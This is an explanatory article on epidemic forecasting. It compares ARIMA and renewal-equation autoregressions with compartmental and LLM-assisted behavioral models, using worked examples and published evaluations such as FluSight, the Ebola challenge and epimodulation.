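Other researchers put a time-series model inside a compartmental one. In *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2018) modelled the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. They represented the incubation and infectious periods with compartments but let the transmission rate vary at random, because in an emergency it was hard to establish what was driving it. In *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes*, Bhatt, Ferguson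 and colleagues (2020) set R with a regression on lockdowns and other measures, then used it to calculate new infections from earlier ones.

### Epidemic equations as autoregressions

At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation above becomes dI/dt = (β − γ)·I. Infections then grow by a constant percentage. With r for β − γ and e(t) for random variation, the log count follows

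ln y(t) = ln y(t−1) + r + e(t)

This is an ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, the same random walk with drift that Lee and Carter used for mortality. If β is 0.9 a week and γ is 0.7, r is 0.2 and cases grow by 22% a week. Growth is the same if β is 1.2 and γ is 1.0, although R, the number of people each case infects, is 1.29 in the first example and 1.20 in the second. An ARIMA model needs only r, so a forecaster who wants to know R has to get the recovery rate from another source.

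The link also holds after the early phase. The renewal equation calculates new infections as

i(t) = R(t)·[g₁·i(t−1) + g₂·i(t−2) + g₃·i(t−3) + …]

The weights g add up to 1 and give the share of a person's onward infections that occur in each week after they are infected. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this equation is an autoregression with known coefficients and that, with suitable weights, it gives the same epidemic as a compartmental model. *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process* (2020) makes the same connection and argues that the renewal equation keeps the benefits of time-series forecasting and has coefficients that an epidemiologist can interpret.

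Suppose that R is 1.2, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last three weeks brought 125, 110 and 100 cases, newest first. The weighted sum is 62.5 + 33 + 20 = 115.5, and multiplying by 1.2 gives 139 cases for next week. Written as an autoregression, the same forecast is

y(t) = 0.60·y(t−1) + 0.36·y(t−2) + 0.24·y(t−3)

If a fifth fewer people are susceptible, R falls from 1.2 to 0.96 and the forecast is 111. The correct coefficients are then 0.48, 0.29 and 0.19, but an autoregression fitted before the fall still uses the earlier ones.

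| Weeks ahead | R stays at 1.2 | R is 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 111 |
| 2 | 155 | 110 |
| 3 | 173 | 109 |

The old equation's forecasts are still too high at first after the lower count is reported. After a week with 111 cases, it forecasts 138 for the following week, whereas an R of 0.96 would give 110. An ARIMA model with a moving-average term or differencing would adjust faster, but still only after the counts have changed.

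Ordinary ARIMA software would not produce these three coefficients. They add up to 1.2, so the series grows without limit, and the software normally restricts the autoregressive coefficients to values that prevent this. ARIMA instead represents growth by differencing the logged series.

Bhatt and colleagues describe how the two approaches can give different forecasts even without a change in behavior. If new infections have been roughly constant, a time-series model may forecast that they will stay constant, while a model that tracks susceptible people forecasts a decline, because each week's infections leave fewer people to infect. Their version also keeps a forecast from exceeding the number of people still susceptible. In a town of 10,000 with 8,000 still susceptible, it replaces the 111 above with 8,000 × (1 − e^(−1.2 × 115.5/10,000)), or 110. The correction is tiny here but matters when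 an outbreak is large relative to the population.

This helps a forecaster only if the number of susceptible people is the main thing that changes and the forecaster can estimate it. A new variant or the end of a lockdown can raise R while immunity is reducing it.

### Ten years of influenza forecasts

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, published in June 2026, compares model types across ten seasons. From 2014–15 to 2019–20, when teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models. From 2021–22 to 2024–25, when they forecast hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference between the types. Ensembles did better overall, and CDC's own ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year.

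The change in target probably explains part of this. Methods that learn regular patterns from the past had plenty of data in the long outpatient series but very little in the new admissions series. But the teams, the scoring method and the epidemics also changed, so the study can't isolate the effect of the target.

There were also few mechanistic models. Mathis and colleagues counted three in a typical week of each of the first two admissions seasons, when teams submitted a median of 20 models a week in 2021–22 and 15 in 2022–23. With so few, one good or bad team can determine how the whole group appears to perform. In the ten-year analysis, teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast more accurately, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. If experienced teams favor one type of model, that type will look better than it is.

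Results for other diseases are similarly inconclusive or favor statistical models. In the dengue challenge, models with mechanistic parts scored lower than purely statistical ones. For COVID-19 cases in the United States, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that no approach was better than the others when compared wave by wave, and that about two-thirds of the models failed to beat a forecast of no change.

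Some seasons are also harder to forecast than others, whatever the method. AMJ's *Which Disease Seasons Are Hardest to Forecast?* describes a 2026 analysis that scored how regular a series is. For influenza admissions in California, the score ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18. Across US states, ensemble forecasts had about 0.5% to 0.9% less error for each additional percentage point. A type of model tested in an irregular season is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to its equations.

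Compartmental models can also learn from past seasons. Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024), in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*, note that researchers usually start such a model afresh each season, so its forecasts can be unlike any past epidemic. Their model uses data from earlier seasons in France to avoid such forecasts.

*Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* found that training on past seasons made forecasts 22.4% more accurate, and that adding emergency department visits improved accuracy by a further 5.3%. Adding biological detail improved accuracy little or not at all. A simplified version of the model ranked among the top performers in FluSight in 2025–26. These results suggest that a compartmental model and an autoregression with the same history and data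 sources would often perform about equally well over a few weeks.

### Adding a limit on growth to ARIMA

If ARIMA's main weakness is that it has no limit on growth, a forecaster can add one. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, call their method epimodulation. It takes any model's forecasts and shrinks them:

adjusted forecast = forecast × e^(−θ × total cases forecast so far)

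The total starts from the forecast date, so the reduction grows with the horizon and the size of the epidemic. The form of the reduction comes from the compartmental equations, in which the susceptible share shrinks exponentially as infections accumulate. The only new parameter, θ, is set to the value that would have made the model's past forecasts most accurate. If shrinking them would not have helped, θ is zero and the forecast is unchanged. With θ = 0.001, the forecasts of 139, 155 and 173 above become 121, 115 and 108.

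Gibson and colleagues tested this on US hospital admissions for COVID-19 from October 2020 to September 2023 and for influenza from January 2022 to May 2023. They started from an automatically chosen ARIMA model, Holt-Winters (an exponential smoothing method) and a spline, which extends a smooth curve. The table gives the reduction in mean absolute error.

| | Overall | Largest wave | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
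|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| COVID-19, Holt-Winters | 12.5% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| COVID-19, spline | 8.2% | 19.8% | −2.0% | 11.3% |
| Influenza, ARIMA | 17.6% | 23.9% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Influenza, Holt-Winters | 17.7% | 24.4% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Influenza, spline | 23.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% | 26.5% |

The gains are largest in the biggest wave and at the longest horizon, which is consistent with the mathematics. The method also improved the COVID-19 hub's ensemble by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% in the weeks before peaks.

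These results are weaker evidence about immunity than about forecasting. The formula adds up only the cases in the forecast, not earlier infections, so it does not estimate how many people are still susceptible. It can only lower a forecast, and Gibson and colleagues describe it as a correction for models that tend to overpredict peaks. Any rule that lowered large forecasts might have produced some of the same gain.

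The tests were also retrospective and, for these three models, measured the accuracy of only the central forecast. The gains for COVID-19 shrank over the three years. A new disease has no earlier wave from which to estimate θ, so the method can't help in the first months of a pandemic. Its developers recommend testing it on past data before relying on it in real time.

### Tests on simulated epidemics

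Because real epidemics happen only once and mix many causes, the organizers of the Ebola forecasting challenge simulated epidemics with an agent-based model of Liberia. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports how eight teams forecast each of four simulated outbreaks at five dates. The organizers added reporting errors and gaps to the data, more in some outbreaks than in others. After the challenge, they also tested an autoregression with three lags, the same form as the equation with coefficients 0.60, 0.36 and 0.24.

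The table shows the average percentage error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

| Outbreak | Autoregression | Median team | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed data, controlled | 31% | 24% | 9% |
| Intermediate data, controlled | 37% | 48% | 40% |
| Poor data, controlled | 124% | 63% | 46% |
| Poor data, uncontrolled | 35% | 24% | 13% |
| All four | 57% | 40% | 27% |

The autoregression was the most accurate of the three in the second outbreak and by far the worst in the third. It had to estimate its coefficients from one short, noisy series, whereas a transmission model can use what researchers already know about the time between Ebola infections.

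Teams with more complex models did not forecast more accurately. One of the two most accurate entries, from Imperial College London, had only two parameters, as did the least accurate, a logistic growth curve. *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence* presents the Imperial method, which Bhatt and colleagues list among earlier uses of the renewal equation. In the challenge, the reproduction number followed a random walk with drift, and the team fitted the model only to recent data. This made it close to an autoregression whose coefficients all rise and fall together.

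The design favored transmission models, because a transmission model generated the outcomes and the teams knew which one. Even so, noisy data led every team to forecast the uncontrolled outbreak poorly. Reporting errors created a false downturn, which most models fitted as a real decline, and none predicted that cases would start rising again. When a separate group refitted the simulator itself to the noisy data, its average error was still 24%.

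ARIMA ranked higher in a much larger simulation. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, tested 14 models on 324 simulated outbreaks of a respiratory disease. By weighted interval score, ARIMA came second for forecasts 7 days ahead and third for 14 days. A vector autoregression that also used data on new infections and mobility came first at both. But relative to the other models, every autoregressive model with fitted coefficients performed worse at 14 days than at 7, and every mechanistic model performed better.

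ARIMA did worse on average percentage error, with 32% at 7 days and 135% at 14, compared with 24% and 47% for one of the compartmental models. Its forecasts were usually good but sometimes extremely wrong, even after Béchade and colleagues dropped the worst 5% of each model's errors. Their setup probably contributed, because they chose an ARIMA(3,0,3), with no differencing, from a search on a single outbreak and used it for all 324. Choosing a separate model for each outbreak might have reduced these failures.

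A comparison of two compartmental models on simulated data tested how much it helps to know a disease's recovery times. One model used the true average recovery times from the simulator, and the other estimated them from the data. The first had only slightly better interval scores and ranked slightly worse on root mean square error, so uncertain recovery rates were not the main problem for a two-week forecast.

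### A behavioral model against automatic ARIMA

People change their behavior during an epidemic, and a basic compartmental model does not represent this any better than ARIMA does. In August 2026, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, reported an attempt to add it. Their system uses a large language model, a type of AI trained on text, in three steps:

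1. Each week, the language model reads a French survey participant's list of contacts from before the pandemic, along with the current rules and the latest epidemic figures. It decides which contacts would still take place.
2. The system adds up the answers from 650 participants to estimate how much each age group mixes with the others.
3. A compartmental model uses these estimates to forecast hospital admissions, which go back to the language model for the following week's decisions.

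Mao and colleagues compared the system with automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and another time-series method, using forecasts of COVID-19 admissions in France made in 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020. At one week ahead, the system had a weighted interval score of 782, against 781 for ARIMA (lower is better). At two to four weeks, it outperformed all the other methods. Its average score over the four horizons was 1,298, compared with 3,047 to 4,148 for the time-series methods. Its 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes, compared with 71% to 83% for the other methods.

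Much of the advantage over ARIMA seems to come from the compartmental model. When Mao and colleagues ran that model without the language model, holding contacts at the level implied by the latest mobility data, it scored 2,443, a fifth better than the best time-series method. The time-series methods had fewer than 20 weekly counts to learn from at the first forecast date and used logged counts, so they probably extended October's exponential growth into November, when a lockdown reversed it.

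The test was retrospective, covered only one wave in one country, and used admissions corrected for reporting delays. The language models also learned from text written after 2020. The instructions hid the disease's name and the dates but still named France and listed its restrictions and case totals. Results were similar when the instructions identified the episode, which could mean that recognizing it made no difference or that the models had recognized it all along.

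### Forecasts and policy questions

A compartmental model that forecasts no better than ARIMA may still be more useful, because it can estimate what would happen under a different policy. In the worked example, if closing bars and offices halved the contacts that spread infection, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and the next week's infections from 139 to 69. ARIMA has no term for contacts. An ARIMAX model with a lockdown variable can estimate the effect of a lockdown only if the series contains one, and it would normally assume that the next lockdown has the same effect. It has little basis for comparing a lockdown now with one in two weeks, because the difference depends on how many people become infected in between.

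Researchers choose models to suit the question. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* found that 18 of 35 compartmental models addressed the effect of measures such as closures and distancing, but only one of four time-series models did. In the Ebola forecasting challenge, only the agent-based entry consistently produced forecasts for individual counties, which matter for deciding where to put treatment beds.

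Policy projections are hard to check. In September 2014, as Viboud and colleagues recount, CDC projected 1.4 million Ebola cases in Sierra Leone and Liberia by January 2015 if nothing slowed the epidemic. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,000 reported cases. The projection helped to bring about a large international response, so the gap is not a forecast error in the usual sense, but the outcome can't confirm the projection either.

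The main objection to compartmental models is that their parameters are often poorly known. At the first date of the Ebola challenge, the teams' estimates of the reproduction number ranged from 1.0 to 2.7, while the simulator's value was between 1.5 and 1.6. Some of this spread arose because the teams had not agreed on how to estimate the number. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 publications, found varied estimates even among studies that used the same data at about the same time. According to the review, models with different reproduction numbers can fit equally well, depending on their other parameters.

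This ambiguity can change the advice drawn from a model. Suppose R was 1.2 at the start, cases have begun to fall during a lockdown, and 1,000 people have died in a region of 1 million. If the disease kills 0.5% of the people it infects, 200,000 have had it. Immunity alone then brings R down to 0.96, and cases will keep falling after the lockdown ends. If it kills 1%, only 100,000 have had it, R without the lockdown is 1.08, and cases will rise again. Both fatality rates can fit the same record of deaths. Bhatt and colleagues describe this problem and recommend estimating the fatality rate separately before fitting the model.

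The effects of individual policies are also hard to separate, because governments often introduced school closures, bans on events and lockdowns within days of each other. Because policy can change so quickly, Bhatt and colleagues suggest reading epidemic forecasts as scenarios rather than predictions.

A policy model can still be tested on the policy that was adopted. Mao and colleagues gave their model the rules France later adopted, but not the admissions that followed. Its average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead. They then used it to estimate that keeping the late-October rules instead of locking down would have led to 46% more admissions over four weeks. The forecast results make this estimate more credible, but it can't be checked directly because France did lock down.
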